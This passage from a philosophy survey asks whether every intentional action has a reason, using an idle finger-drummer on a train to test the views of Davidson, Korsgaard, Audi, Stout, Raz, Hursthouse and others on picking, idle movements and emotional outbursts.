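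Suppose instead that the desire is a separate state, which we could detect by other means. Davidson needs it to be one. He contrasts desires with solubility, which he treats as nothing more than a readiness to dissolve in water. A desire, he says, has other signs, including the feelings in which it shows itself and actions for which it is not the reason. If the steward put a tray where the drummer's hand was, she might feel thwarted and move to the armrest, and we would then have good grounds for saying that she had wanted to drum. Or she might fold her hands without noticing that she had stopped, and then the only sign of the desire would be the drumming it is supposed to explain. A passing fancy may leave no other trace, and many people who drum on tables do feel an urge to. But the theory requires such a desire for every idle action, and if desires are separate states, a definition cannot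 guarantee that.

Davidson also compares actions whose timing we cannot explain to the collapse of a bridge. We may know that a structural defect was responsible without knowing what set off the collapse. The comparison would fit a drummer who cannot say why she began when she did. But engineers can look for the defect in the wreckage, whereas the drummer's desire may have left no such evidence. In his later essays, Davidson ties the attribution of desires to norms of rational interpretation, which might give him other grounds for attributing one to her.

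Even if a desire causes the drumming, it may not be her reason. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, considers someone who waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. Her reason is that fact, not her belief in it, and Alvarez treats desires the same way. Korsgaard (2011), in *Agindo por uma razão*, the Portuguese translation of *Acting for a reason*, makes a similar argument. If Jack is travelling to Chicago to help his mother, it would be odd for him to explain the trip with "because I wanted to", since what matters to him is that she needs help. Korsgaard allows that Jack's desires may matter more if his mother needs nothing and he is going only because he will enjoy her company. The drummer does not claim to enjoy drumming, so her desire, if she has one, would be only an explanatory reason, like her restlessness after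 the journey.

### The same movements with and without a reason

Suppose a percussionist across the aisle is drumming too, with exactly the same movements, to practise his part for a concert that evening. If both passengers are acting, does his reason make what he is doing a different action from hers?

In one sense they perform different actions, since there are two people and two events. But Davidson denies that an agent's purposes and the effects of his movements add to the number of actions. They give us more ways to describe the same action. When a queen moves her hand, empties a vial into the king's ear and so kills him, she performs one action with several descriptions, and the killing takes no longer than the movement of her hand. Likewise, the percussionist's reason lets us also describe his drumming as "practising his part". The idle drumming has no such further description, but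 it is just as complete an event.

In 1969 Davidson suggested that events are identical if they have the same causes and effects. By this criterion, a reason, being a cause, would help determine which event an action is, but the coffee that made the drummer restless would do so in the same way. Davidson later accepted W. V. Quine's objection that the criterion was circular.

Korsgaard includes much more in an action. *Korsgaard on Self-Constitution* (2017) explains that she distinguishes an act, such as drumming, from an action, which is an act together with the agent's end in doing it. People do the act for the sake of the end, but they do the whole action for its own sake. According to *Korsgaard, Reasons, and an Internalist Problem* (2009), asking for someone's reason therefore means asking for a description of both the act and the end that shows why the two together seemed worth doing.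 The percussionist's action is drumming-in-order-to-practise, and drumming without that end would have been a different action.

The idle drummer performs an act, but not for any further end. Korsgaard could say that drumming is its own end. But she holds that an agent's choice expresses her endorsement of doing this act for this end, and the drummer may find nothing in drumming to endorse. If drumming is not its own end, Korsgaard has to say that the two passengers perform the same act but only the percussionist performs an action. She does allow for agents who endorse nothing. Her essay describes a lioness defending her cubs as an agent and not a mechanism, because the aim of protecting them guides her movements. The drummer lacks even an aim, so if having one is what makes the lioness an agent, controlling her fingers is not enough to make the drummer one.

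Robert Audi argues that the reason for an action is not part of the action. In *The Scope of Intention* (Audi, 2017), he calls phrases like "doing it because I promised" double-barrelled because they report both what someone did and why. He separates the two by the questions they answer. "He was drumming" answers "What did he do?", and "to practise" answers "For what reason?" By this test, the passengers did the same thing, but only one of them did it for a reason. Audi admits that we often learn what people are really doing by learning their aims, as when a man helps a woman load her groceries so that he can pick her pocket. But he says this relates one intended act to another and does not make a reason part of either.

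He also argues from control. Suppose someone has promised to help with a task and would also profit from helping, and either would be enough to move her. She can decide whether to help, but apparently she can't decide at will to help because of the promise and not because of the profit. If the reason were part of what she did, it should be as much up to her as the rest of it.

Audi adds a regress argument in a footnote. Suppose that drumming-in-order-to-practise is something the percussionist intentionally does, and that every intentional action has a reason. Then he needs a reason for drumming-in-order-to-practise, perhaps that he wants to keep his job. But drumming-in-order-to-practise-in-order-to-keep-his-job is also something he intentionally does, so it needs a reason too. Nobody's mind can hold an endless series of ever longer reasons, so he must do some intentional action for no reason.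 Anyone who holds that reasons are parts of actions must therefore give up the claim that every intentional action has a reason. Korsgaard might stop the regress at the start, since on her view the reason for the whole action is that the act and the end together seem worth choosing, not some further end.

Audi stops it by keeping reasons out of actions. But he also describes action for a reason as the most plausible conception of intentional action. If he is right, then he, like Davidson, must either find a reason for the passenger's idle drumming or deny that she is drumming intentionally.

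## Is reason explanation itself normative? 1970 to 2008

Davidson and Audi both treat "Why are you drumming?" as a request for a fact about the drummer, namely what moved her, if anything did. Other philosophers call reason explanations normative, meaning that they also involve standards for how people ought to think or act. This view could help defend the claim that every intentional action is open to reason explanation. If some standard makes it right to look for the drummer's reason, it may be right to look even though she has none.

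Whether that works depends on what "normative" means, because philosophers use the word for at least four claims:

- A reason explanation shows that the agent did what she ought to have done, or something close to it.
- Norms of rationality limit the reasons that an interpreter may ascribe to someone.
- An action is an event that happens because it should.
- A reason is due from anyone who acts, so an action done for no reason lacks something.

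### Showing that an action was the thing to do

Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, quotes John McDowell's 1985 claim that concepts such as belief and desire belong in explanations that make things intelligible by revealing them "to be, or to approximate to being, as they rationally ought to be". McDowell contrasted these with explanations that present an event as one more instance of how things tend to happen. We understand why the woman ran along the platform once we see that running was sensible because the train was about to leave. If we know only that she runs along platforms most mornings, we could have predicted that she would run, but we don't yet see the point of her running.

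"She was restless, and restless people tend to drum" explains the drumming only as an instance of how things tend to happen. It doesn't show that she ought to have drummed, or nearly ought to have. "Approximate" covers people who fall short of a standard, such as a traveller who plans her route sensibly but misreads one line of the timetable. The drummer doesn't fall short of any standard, because idle drumming is merely permissible. Many choices that people do have reasons for are also merely permissible. The shopper ought to take a tin if she needs tomatoes, but it isn't true that she ought to take the left-hand one.

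McDowell could accept this, because he is saying that concepts like belief have their "proper home" in explanations of this sort, not that every action has one. But then his claim cannot explain why it was proper for the passenger to ask, because it describes what a successful reason explanation achieves, and nobody can give one for the drumming.

Davidson had made a weaker claim in 1963, that reason explanations justify actions in a "somewhat anaemic" sense, by showing that there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view. Rowland Stout (2005), in *Action*, finds a similar idea in Anscombe. If we ask why a liquid dissolved some salt, the answer gives the reason why it happened, but that isn't the liquid's reason and doesn't justify anything. An explanation of why someone is waving a flag justifies waving it, in some weak sense. When someone answers "no reason",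 which Anscombe accepted as an answer, even this weak justification is missing.

Johannes Roessler points out that Davidson's remark leaves open whether there really was something to be said for the action or whether the agent only thought so. Most philosophers believe that an explainer can stay neutral about this. Roessler explores a less neutral view, drawn from Anscombe's treatment of "Why?" as a question one person asks another. On this view, to accept the agent's answer is, in basic cases, to accept that her action helps to bring about something desirable. If the passenger accepts the percussionist's answer that he is practising for a concert, he agrees that there is some good in the percussionist's playing well that evening. Manson (2004), in *Reason explanation*, also treats explanations as answers that relieve one agent's puzzlement about another, and places them in people's ordinary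 exchanges about the world and what to do in it rather than in a theory of mental states.

This may seem to ask too much of explainers. They would have to endorse a little of everything they understood, and telling people what you are doing would be rather like asking for their help. Roessler replies that the commitment is small. If a photographer tells us that he wants a picture of Marilyn Monroe, we can accept his reason without having to help him, since we may lack the skill or the opportunity, or have something better to do. We may acquire a reason not to get in his way, but Roessler doesn't think that is too much to ask. If the photographer wanted to assassinate her, we would not fully share his reason.

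But we might still fully understand why the assassin was waiting by the stage door. A detective can give a jury a complete explanation of the assassin's movements without seeing any good in them. Roessler mentions philosophers who hold that we can make sense of people acting on false beliefs only because we can make sense of people responding to real reasons. A similar reply might apply to the assassin, but anyone who gave it would be conceding that we can explain his conduct without accepting his reason.

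The drummer acts for no reason, so the passenger has none to accept or reject. Roessler concedes in a note that trivial actions such as doodling may be intentional without being open to rational explanation, and he restricts his claim to actions that people perform with a certain intention. He therefore gives up claim 1, at least for idle actions.

### Things that happen because they should

Stout's own account connects norms with the causes of actions. He developed it in his doctoral thesis, *The Teleological Explanation of Action* (1991), and published it as *Things That Happen Because They Should* (1996). In one of his examples, Boris returns a jacket because he can't afford it. Davidson would say that the immediate explanation is that Boris *believes* he can't afford it. Stout objects to putting the belief first. He agrees that beliefs and intentions can explain what people do, but argues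 that we can ascribe them to someone only because we can already explain some of his behaviour by the facts that justify it. In *Internalising Practical Reasons* (2004), he adds that if only the state of believing causes the action, the facts that justify the action play no further part once the agent has the belief.

Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, illustrates the disagreement with Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She may like lilies, or she may dislike them but appreciate any gift of flowers. Either fact could justify buying them, and the disagreement is over what makes one of them Ashwin's reason. On a view like Davidson's, the belief he acts on determines which fact is his reason. On Stout's view, his reason is the fact that must hold for buying lilies, as the correct account of the process describes it, to suit his purpose.

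Stout therefore has to show how a process can adjust its results to what is rational without any reference to inner states. His example is posting a letter, and the explanation has four steps:

1. Start with a goal, such as Mr X's getting a letter.
2. Work out the best way to achieve it in the circumstances. If Mr X has a postal address, that is to post the letter.
3. Change the circumstances. If Mr X has no postal address, the best way may be to give the letter to someone who can take it round.
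4. See whether the sender's behaviour would change to match. If what he does depends in this way on what would be best, he does it because it is best, and achieving the goal is its purpose.

None of these steps mentions a belief or a desire. The sender posts the letter because posting letters generally gets them delivered. That is already true when he sets out, so the letter's later arrival doesn't have to cause the posting.

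Stout tries to make this convincing with the story of a creature, the Blob, that appears in a woman's garden. It crawls over the grass, and when she drops it into the swimming pool it finds a way to swim, but so far it is no more adaptable than a simple animal. Then it heads for a bowl of milk, and she keeps moving the bowl. The Blob goes off the other way, breaks off a bamboo stem, returns by a roundabout route and jabs her in the shins whenever she approaches. She would surely credit it with a purpose, though she knows nothing about its insides.

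People also do things that are not best. Someone wiring a plug may misremember the colours and attach the blue wire to the live terminal. Stout says that the process that normally tracks what is rational has gone wrong, and that a partial version of it is producing what would be rational if blue belonged on the live terminal. On his account, to believe that blue belongs there is to have one's behaviour produced in this way. Similarly, to intend something is to have one's behaviour produced by a process that works as if that thing were rational.

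An act that nothing favours is harder to fit into Stout's account. He discusses Buridan's ass, a donkey standing between two equally attractive piles of hay. A procedure for working out what the donkey should do could include an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, but a donkey that went left one day and right the next would then be following different procedures. The procedure could instead be just "go left or right", which Stout thinks would become unmanageable in a course of action with several such choices. Or it could be indeterminate, so that the process it describes may turn out either way. Stout thinks it must be indeterminate to represent how people actually work, since they often act with no reason for doing one thing rather than another. On this account, the shopper takes a tin because she should, but that doesn't explain why she takes the left-hand one.

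If an action is an event that happens because it should, the drummer's drumming is not an action, since it is not one of several equally good ways of doing something she should do. The passenger who asks for her reason has then mistaken what he is seeing. Stout has some ways of avoiding this result. He allows that feeling like a cup of coffee may be enough to make it right to have one. Drumming could be like that, but then the drummer would have a reason. He also suggests that, where someone's long-term aims leave open what to do, short-term processes might account for idle curiosity and "just feeling like doing something", but he leaves this to future research.

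His account of intention offers another possible solution. Perhaps the drumming comes from a process that works as if drumming were the thing to do. But the drummer does not think it is, so this explanation relies on a supposition she would reject.

We could explain her drumming better with a weaker principle, that it happens because it is permissible rather than because it should happen. She would stop if her cup began to slide or if someone asked her to, so her drumming is sensitive to reasons against it even though there are none in its favour. That separates it from a twitch, which would go on regardless. But adopting this principle means giving up Stout's definition, and it gives the passenger no grounds for expecting a reason in favour of drumming.

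Butterfill thinks Stout and Davidson are right about different actions. People who notice that the last bus is about to leave may start running without considering whether they hope to reach it in time or to make the driver wait. They run because running is in fact reasonable. At other times people act because they *find* their actions reasonable. Idle drumming fits neither description, so Butterfill's two kinds of purposive action do not cover everything people do on purpose.

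### Norms for the interpreter

From 1970, Davidson also argued that to find out what another person thinks, an interpreter has to assume that the person is mostly rational and mostly right about the world, by the interpreter's own standards. This is his principle of charity. The interpreter can't observe beliefs and desires one at a time, and so needs the assumption to choose between combinations that would explain the same action. Someone who buys an umbrella, for example, may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. In a phrase that Grüne-Yanoff quotes, the interpreter has to find the other person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

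Davidson saw charity as a requirement for ascribing attitudes, not a courtesy. He compared ascribing attitudes to measuring lengths. We can assign numbers to lengths only because, if one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. In the same way, he thought, we can ascribe beliefs and preferences only to someone whose attitudes mostly fit together. He allowed for mistakes that are reasonable in the circumstances. A man who sees a ketch and takes it for a yawl, a similar sailing boat, may have poor eyesight, or a normally reliable friend may have taught him the wrong way to tell them apart.

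Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which he applies to machines as well as people, rests on a similar assumption. Someone who adopts the stance predicts what a thing will do by working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and then what would be rational for it to do given those beliefs and wants. Dennett uses "rational" as a "general-purpose term of cognitive approval" and connects it with methods that usually work, not with the laws of logic. Stout complains that this is too loose, because a system could seem to follow reason without really doing so.

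Both accounts can explain why it is proper for the passenger to look for the drummer's reason. He can understand her only by treating her as someone whose movements mostly have a point, so he looks for the point of this one, and he can't know beforehand that it has none. When she says "no reason", charity does not require him to invent one. Crediting her with the belief that drumming speeds up the train, for example, would make her seem less rational. Since he must also assume that she is mostly right, he has some grounds for taking her word about herself, and he is right to stop looking.

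This account has the same drawback as O'Brien's explanation of why it is proper to ask. We learn nothing special about action from the passenger's search, because he uses the same method to make sense of people's beliefs, hopes and fears. He might also properly look for the point of a movement that turned out to be a twitch. The justification for looking depends on Davidson's claim that interpretation is impossible without norms of rationality, which many philosophers dispute.

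Grüne-Yanoff is one of them. He distinguishes two demands on someone who explains an action. The rationality requirement tells her to make the agent as rational as possible. The intelligibility requirement tells her only to find a general rule that leads from the agent's attitudes to his intention. It can be a bad rule for thinking, provided that it doesn't allow every conclusion, because a rule that would fit anything the agent did explains nothing. Three examples are meant to show that an explanation can succeed while meeting only the intelligibility requirement:

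- In a 1971 experiment, Wason and Shapiro showed people four cards with A, B, 2 and 3 on them. Each card had a letter on one side and a number on the other. They asked which cards one would need to turn over to test the statement that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is the A and the 3, but most people picked only the A. We can explain this by supposing that they infer "even" from "A", but do not infer "not A" from "not even".
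- A wishful thinker sees that something is the case, believes that it will lead to a result she dreads, and concludes that it is not the case.
- In southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the proportion of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths differed accordingly. Grüne-Yanoff argues that most mothers simply copied those around them, although they could have seen that more children were dying.

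These examples count more against McDowell than against Davidson. They suggest that we can explain an action without showing it to be even roughly what the agent ought to have done. But the people who picked only the A had understood the instructions, could read the cards and wanted to get the answer right. We rely on this background when we diagnose their mistake, and it is what Davidson's principle is about. Grüne-Yanoff has a stronger argument against Davidson, about preferences. Davidson thought that people's preferences would lose their connection with choice if they preferred one thing to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. But Schwartz (1972) found a way to derive choices from preferences that break the usual rule, so a theory can make sense of widespread violations as well as occasional lapses.

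If Grüne-Yanoff is right, the assumption that people are rational is a good starting point that an explainer can drop when the evidence goes against it. The passenger may still look for the drummer's reason, much as an engineer looks for a fault, but no norm of rationality requires him to. "No reason" also cannot satisfy the intelligibility requirement, because a rule that led from no attitudes to an intention to drum would lead just as well to an intention to whistle.

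Grüne-Yanoff adds that the two requirements apply to different people. Norms of rationality govern how agents should think, whether or not anyone wants to explain what they do. The demand for intelligibility applies to explainers, including natural scientists. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, quotes Thomas Nagel's worry about separating explanation from justification in this way. Nagel wrote that if explanations never address whether agents had adequate reason to act, it would follow that "we don't really act for reasons at all". Grüne-Yanoff answers that people do judge their reasons when they decide what to do, but someone explaining a past action can describe those judgements without making any of her own.

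Philosophers of social science have had a related dispute about whether norms themselves explain what people do. Mark Risjord gives norms a full part in explaining action, Karsten Stueber takes an intermediate position, and David Henderson denies that they have any part. In *Norms, normative principles, and explanation* (2002), Henderson argues that nothing with normative force explains what anyone does, whether we think of explanations as answers to questions or as accounts of what in the world is responsible for an event. *Pluralism about practical reasons and reason explanations* (2021) gives the example of a daycare centre with a rule that children put their shoes in the cabinet. The rule helps us predict where a girl will put her shoes, but it can influence what she does only if she knows about it. Henderson can say that her acceptance of the rule explains her behaviour, and would explain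 it just as well if the rule had no authority over her.

The opposing view has some force because we identify a reason by what it favours. If reasons are also causes, causal explanations of action seem to involve norms already. Henderson can allow that descriptions of a group's norms explain its members' behaviour, since one can describe what people accept without endorsing it. In *Explaining Normativity*, Turner (2007) questions whether normativity adds anything to ordinary explanation.

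Henderson's argument does not rule out a norm that makes it proper to ask the drummer for a reason. He denies that norms explain actions, but such a norm would apply to the drummer herself, whatever explained her drumming.

### When a reason is due

Suppose that agents ought to have reasons for what they do, so that an action done for no reason is missing something. A comparison with competitive games, which Schwenkler uses in the later dispute over Anscombe's question, illustrates this idea. Nothing is missing when two friends kick a ball about in a park without a score, but something is missing when nobody has kept the score of a cup match, because a match is supposed to have one. A latecomer to the match can properly ask what the score is, even if nobody can tell him. On this view, the passenger can likewise properly ask for the drummer's reason for drumming but not for her reason for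 sneezing, because only the drumming is supposed to have one.

Unlike charity, this would mean that something about actions makes it proper to ask for a reason. The question would also remain proper after the drummer had answered "no reason". Hieronymi's account suggests how the details might go. In her example, Erin leaves a room because she thinks the meeting is over. On Hieronymi's account, Erin has settled the question whether to leave, and has settled it for that reason. In settling it she intends to leave, and she then carries out the intention. A reason is a consideration that bears on such a question, or that the agent takes to bear on it. Hieronymi's account covers only actions done for reasons, but we can extend it to the drummer. She too has settled whether to drum, but not on the basis of any consideration. An account of her drumming has a place for a reason, unlike an account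 of her sneeze.

The absence of a reason need not be a fault, however. Someone who makes up her mind that it will rain tomorrow with nothing to go on has a belief she shouldn't have, but she does nothing wrong if she makes up her mind to drum with nothing to go on. The rationalist in *Beyond rationalism how reasons explain action* would disagree. He thinks that if people could say only that they had no reason to prefer A to B and that they did A, their choices would baffle observers and be a mystery even to themselves. This is hard to believe of the shopper, who won't be baffled that she took the left-hand tin.

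If a reason is always due, then idle drumming is defective, and it is hard to see what the defect is. The drumming itself may be good, the drummer isn't being careless or unreasonable, and it is far from obvious that her life would go better if she had a reason for every hum and doodle. Anscombe's man with the green books on his roof is a better example of someone who lacks a reason he should have, because he has gone to a lot of trouble and his neighbours expect it to have had a point. But if reasons are due only for actions that take trouble or do harm, many intentional actions don't need one.

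The passenger may feel that the drummer owes him a reason because the noise disturbs him. He may well be right, but he would have as much of a complaint if she were kicking his seat without noticing. She would owe him an explanation for disturbing him whether or not she meant to do it.

One could try to defend the idea that idle actions lack something by comparing them with "paradigm" actions, which people do for reasons, though O'Brien criticises this use of "paradigm". A more modest view is that agents owe only an answer. The drummer then owes the passenger a truthful reply, and "no reason" is enough. This view fits how easily people give and accept that answer, but it gives up the idea that her drumming lacks anything. It leaves only the claim that agents are answerable for what they do, which Maher could accept without supposing that they always ought to have reasons.

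## Whims, ties and outbursts, 1977 to 2021: are there intentional actions without reasons?

So far we have assumed that the drummer drums intentionally and for no reason. Someone who believes that every intentional action has a reason can object that she has a reason she overlooks, or that her drumming is not intentional. Philosophers have tried these objections on choices between equally good options, idle movements and emotional outbursts, all cases in which people say they acted for "no reason".

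### Picking a tin

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser examined cases like the shopper's in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). By their definitions, we choose when differences in our preferences determine which alternative we take, and we pick when we take one even though we are indifferent between them. They also require that a picker prefer taking either option to taking neither, because someone who doesn't care which tin she gets may not care whether she gets one at all.

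The shopper has a reason to take the left-hand tin, but no reason to take it *rather than* the right-hand one. It is natural to say that she has no reason to take the left-hand tin, but this confuses lacking a reason to take it with lacking a reason to prefer it. If her son asks "Why did you take that tin?", she can truthfully say that they need tomatoes for supper. The tin contains tomatoes, which counts equally in favour of taking either one. "No reason" would be the right answer if her son held up the other tin and asked what was wrong with it.

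She could try to supply the missing reason by tossing a coin. But she would have no more reason to let heads stand for the left-hand tin than for the right-hand one, so she would face another tie. She does have a good reason to pick a tin, since supper will be late if she keeps looking for a difference, but that reason favours both tins equally.

In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone (2011) says that when reasons fail to single out an option, the agent has to fall back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Perhaps the shopper's left hand was free, or she saw the left-hand tin first. Either fact would be an explanatory reason but not her reason. The causal process settles only which tin she reaches for. Her reaching is still something she does rather than something that merely happens to her, since she guides her hand to the tin and would switch to the other one if she noticed a dent.

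Outside shops, exact ties are less common than cases where reasons fail to rank very different options, a problem Joseph Raz discussed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and "Incommensurability and Agency" (1997). Suppose a woman with a free evening can go to a concert or visit a friend, and neither seems better. If the options were exactly equal, a small discount on the ticket would make the concert better, just as a penny off the left-hand tin would give the shopper a reason to take it. Often the discount makes no difference, which shows that the options are incommensurable rather than equal. Raz held that reasons typically make several options eligible without requiring any of them, and that the agent then chooses by using the will. He understood the will as an ability to choose and act intentionally, not as a further reason.

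If the woman goes to the concert for the music, she has a reason that doesn't apply to visiting her friend, whereas the shopper's reason applied to both tins. But the music didn't make the concert the better option, so it doesn't fully explain why she went there *rather than* to her friend's. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* discusses "Hard Cases", in which the agent's reasons don't favour one option over the others, yet it seems wrong to pick arbitrarily. Someone torn between two careers may feel that he shouldn't choose one the way the shopper picks a tin. The paper points out that a reason can bear on a choice without being a reason for any of the options. He might, for example, have a reason to think for another month, though he may still find nothing to favour either career at the end of it.

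The woman and the shopper still acted for a reason. Reasons always leave some details of an action open. The percussionist is practising for his concert, but he had no reason to start at seven minutes past the hour rather than eight. If people acted for a reason only when it ruled out every alternative, hardly anyone would ever do so.

### Doodles, crossed legs and a wandering tongue

Brian O'Shaughnessy, in *The Will* (1980), discussed movements that people make without noticing, such as a man moving his tongue about in his mouth while absorbed in a book. O'Shaughnessy called this a sub-intentional act. The man does move his tongue, whereas he doesn't beat his heart, but he isn't moving it intentionally under any description. If someone asks him why he is doing it, he will say that he didn't know he was, and on Anscombe's account he thereby refuses the question. If O'Shaughnessy is right,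 Davidson was wrong to think that every action is intentional under some description. But because the tongue movement isn't intentional, it isn't an example of an *intentional* action without a reason.

If the man notices his tongue moving and keeps moving it, he is in the same position as the drummer. People can also doodle or cross their legs with or without noticing. A woman on the phone may find a page of spirals that she can't remember drawing, or she may watch her pen as she draws another spiral.

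People can also act without planning to and still know what they are doing. Pacherie (2002), in *Emotion and Action*, borrows John Searle's example of someone who sits thinking about a philosophical problem, then suddenly gets up and starts pacing the room. No earlier desire or purpose prompted him. She also describes a well-drilled soldier who clicks his heels when ordered to attention, although he wants to start a mutiny and can't stop himself. Pacherie uses both examples against the theory that a belief and a desire must cause every action. Only the pacing man much resembles the drummer, because he could sit down again if his footsteps were disturbing someone.

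The pacing man may say that he got up "because I felt like it", and the drummer may say that she is drumming "because I wanted to". Davidson treated wanting to do something as a reason for doing it. In *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*, Alvarez argues that such answers never give the agent's reason. In her example, Andrew returns some stolen property and says he did it because he wanted to. He may mean that nobody forced him, which rules out some reasons but doesn't give one. He may mean that he had no ulterior motive and returned the property because it was the decent thing to do, in which case his reason was the decency of returning it, not his wanting to. Or he may have acted on an impulse, which explains what he did but isn't something he saw in its favour.

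Alvarez supports this with a more general argument about wanting. If someone sells her car to save money, the saving is her reason both for wanting to sell it and for selling it. We can know that she wants to sell it without knowing what speaks in favour of selling, even in her own eyes. So if the drummer has no reason for wanting to drum, wanting to drum doesn't give her a reason for drumming.

In the case Alvarez considers closest to an exception, a man at a lecture notices a loose thread on the jacket of the person in front and wants to remove it. He holds back at first, but the desire becomes so distracting that he gives in. Alvarez thinks the man's reason is that he will be able to concentrate once the thread is gone, not that he wants to remove it. The drummer would have a similar reason if she drummed to relieve her restlessness. She would also have a reason if she drummed because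 she likes drumming, since the prospect of enjoying something is a reason to do it. But restlessness can make someone drum her fingers when she isn't seeking relief or pleasure, and then she has no reason of either kind.

### Must the agent see something good in it?

In *On the Guise of the Good*, Raz (2008) tries to keep intentional action connected to reasons without inventing reasons for idle acts. He defends a version of the ancient view that people who act intentionally see some good in what they are doing. He starts from Anscombe's point that they know what they are doing. People can also know about things that merely happen to them, but when someone acts intentionally, her beliefs about the action lead her to do it and guide her until it is finished. Raz infers that she approves of the action in some respect, and so believes that it has some value.

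David Velleman had mocked this view in 1992, saying that the agent it describes, who does nothing without thinking it desirable, "is, let us face it, a square". Raz replies that square people also run their fingers through their hair for no reason, but such examples persuade him to narrow the thesis by distinguishing two kinds of intention. An independent intention is one that a person can have while doing something else, as someone can intend to finish a paper while asleep. An embedded intention is only an aspect of the way a person acts. Someone who sips water while worrying about a flaw in his argument drinks intentionally, because his beliefs about what he is doing guide his movements, but he may have no independent intention to drink.

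Raz thinks that an independent intention always involves a belief in some reason for the action. People who stroke their hair or scratch idly at a table act intentionally, but typically with no reason or purpose in mind, so they act without an independent intention. He doesn't rely on their saying "no reason", because they might mean only that they have no reason worth mentioning. His revised thesis covers only actions done with an independent intention, so it excludes the drummer.

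He then argues that idle acts do little to undermine the original idea, because they are less than fully intentional. The agent's attention is elsewhere, so if her fingers lose their rhythm, she may not notice, and she won't mind. Idle acts are also mostly simple, routine bodily movements. Kicking a ball or turning on a tap takes attention, and Raz thinks nobody can attend to doing such a thing without believing it has a point. He makes a similar exception for a woman who puts on a dress and takes it off again under post-hypnotic suggestion, and for a kleptomaniac who walks out of a shop with a tin of gherkins. Their purposes come from a hypnotist or a disorder, so their actions are not completely their own.

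Raz's description fits a lot of drumming, but not all of it. Once the passenger asks his question, the drummer pays attention to her fingers. She may shrug and go on for a few more bars, notice when she misses a beat, and still have no reason. Someone out for a walk can also kick a stone along the path attentively and for no reason.

Raz could insist that the drummer must see some good in drumming. He attributes such a belief to Johnny, who slaps his bathwater with his palm because "that's what fish do", even if Johnny denies that there is any good in it. But Raz has grounds for this besides the thesis, since Johnny's having fun is an obvious reason for the slapping and nothing else explains it. The drummer's restlessness does explain her drumming, so by Raz's own standard we shouldn't credit her with a belief in its value if the thesis is our only ground for doing so. Even if her drumming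 is intentional only to a lesser degree, it is still intentional, so it remains a counterexample to the claim that *every* intentional action has a reason.

Kieran Setiya rejects the thesis for deliberate actions too. As Raz reports his view, people act for a reason if they have an explanation of what they are doing and why, whether or not they think the explanation recommends doing it. Raz objects with the example of Jill, who kills Jim. She was jealous of him, felt a sudden rage, and wanted to inherit his money. All three facts may help to explain the killing, but only her wish to inherit explains why she decided to kill him instead of resisting the urge. The drummer's explanation, "I'm restless", is more like Jill's rage than her wish to inherit. If believing such an explanation were enough for acting for a reason, the drummer might have a reason, but only because we had relabelled an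 explanatory reason. Setiya's view does have the advantage of not attributing to the drummer a belief in the value of drumming.

Raz's most difficult case, which he owes to Heuer, is Jamie. There has been a horrible accident outside Jamie's window. Jamie can do nothing for the injured, knows the sight will sicken him, and could resist the urge to look, but he goes to the window. He says there is nothing good about looking. Jamie is paying full attention and has not been hypnotised, so Raz can't call his action less than fully intentional. Raz concludes that Jamie does see some good in looking, perhaps relief from the urge or a pleasure he doesn't want to admit, and that he is not being completely honest with himself.

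That may be true of many onlookers. But, as with the loose thread, relief is Jamie's reason only if he looks in order to get it. Velleman suggests that people can instead treat a feature of an action as if it counted in favour of acting, without believing that it does. Jamie could then give in to his urge and still be honest in saying that he saw no good in looking.

### Kicking the door

Rosalind Hursthouse's "Arational Actions" (1991) is about people in the grip of an emotion. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, list six of her examples. People rumple a loved one's hair, jump up and down for joy, kick a door in anger, and cover their faces in the dark because they are ashamed. Someone full of hatred gouges holes in a picture of her enemy, and a grieving widower rolls around in his dead wife's clothes. An action is arational, in Hursthouse's sense, if it meets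 three conditions:

1. The agent does it intentionally.
2. The agent does not do it for a reason. She isn't doing it in order to achieve something that would show the favourable light in which she saw it, so she lacks a suitable belief to go with her desire.
3. She would not have done it if she had not been in the grip of an emotion, and the fact that she was in its grip explains the action as much as anything else does.

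Some actions of these types don't meet the second condition. For example, a father who rumples his daughter's hair to show that he loves her has an ordinary reason. Hursthouse claims only that people often do such things without an aim of that kind.

Hursthouse allows that these people have desires but denies that they always have the belief that Davidson's theory requires. Speaks illustrates this with someone who kicks a broken refrigerator. The kicker wants it to work, but on Davidson's theory he must also believe, absurdly, that kicking it will make it work. Hursthouse considers two less absurd beliefs, that the action will express the emotion and that it will bring pleasure. She replies that people often act out of emotion with neither aim. Someone who covers her face in the dark, for example, has nobody to show her shame to and is unlikely to be enjoying herself.

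Michael Smith (1998) proposed a different pair of desire and belief. The widower wants to roll around in his dead wife's clothes, and he believes he can do so just by doing what he is doing. Smith admitted that this explanation is "distinctly unsatisfying" because it leaves out why anyone would want to do that. So he added that grief disposes people to have such desires. On his view, grief explains the desire, but only the desire and the belief make the rolling around an action rather than a mere happening.

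But we can construct a desire-belief pair like this for anything a person does on purpose, including drumming, and it never shows the favourable light that Hursthouse was asking about. Speaks raises two further objections to pairing a desire to kick the refrigerator with a belief about how to move one's leg. The pair would show that the man moved his leg intentionally, not that he kicked the refrigerator intentionally, and it is far from obvious that people always have beliefs about how their movements produce their actions.

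Peter Goldie (2000) looked for a desire that the emotion itself makes intelligible. In his example, Jane hates Joan and scratches out the eyes in a photograph of her. Hatred makes sense of a desire to scratch out a rival's eyes, whereas a desire to damage a photograph is puzzling. Civilised standards stop Jane from trying to scratch out Joan's eyes, so she only wishes to do it, meaning that she has the desire and imagines satisfying it.

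Scarantino and Nielsen object that Jane could imagine this and leave the photograph alone. To explain why she scratched it, Goldie would also have to cite a desire to scratch the photograph, which is the sort of desire Smith relied on. Goldie's account has more trouble with a person who kicks a table, because the table need not stand for anyone. He conceded that Hursthouse's explanation probably applies in such cases, and that the person was simply in the grip of the emotion.

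### Are the belief and the desire doing any work?

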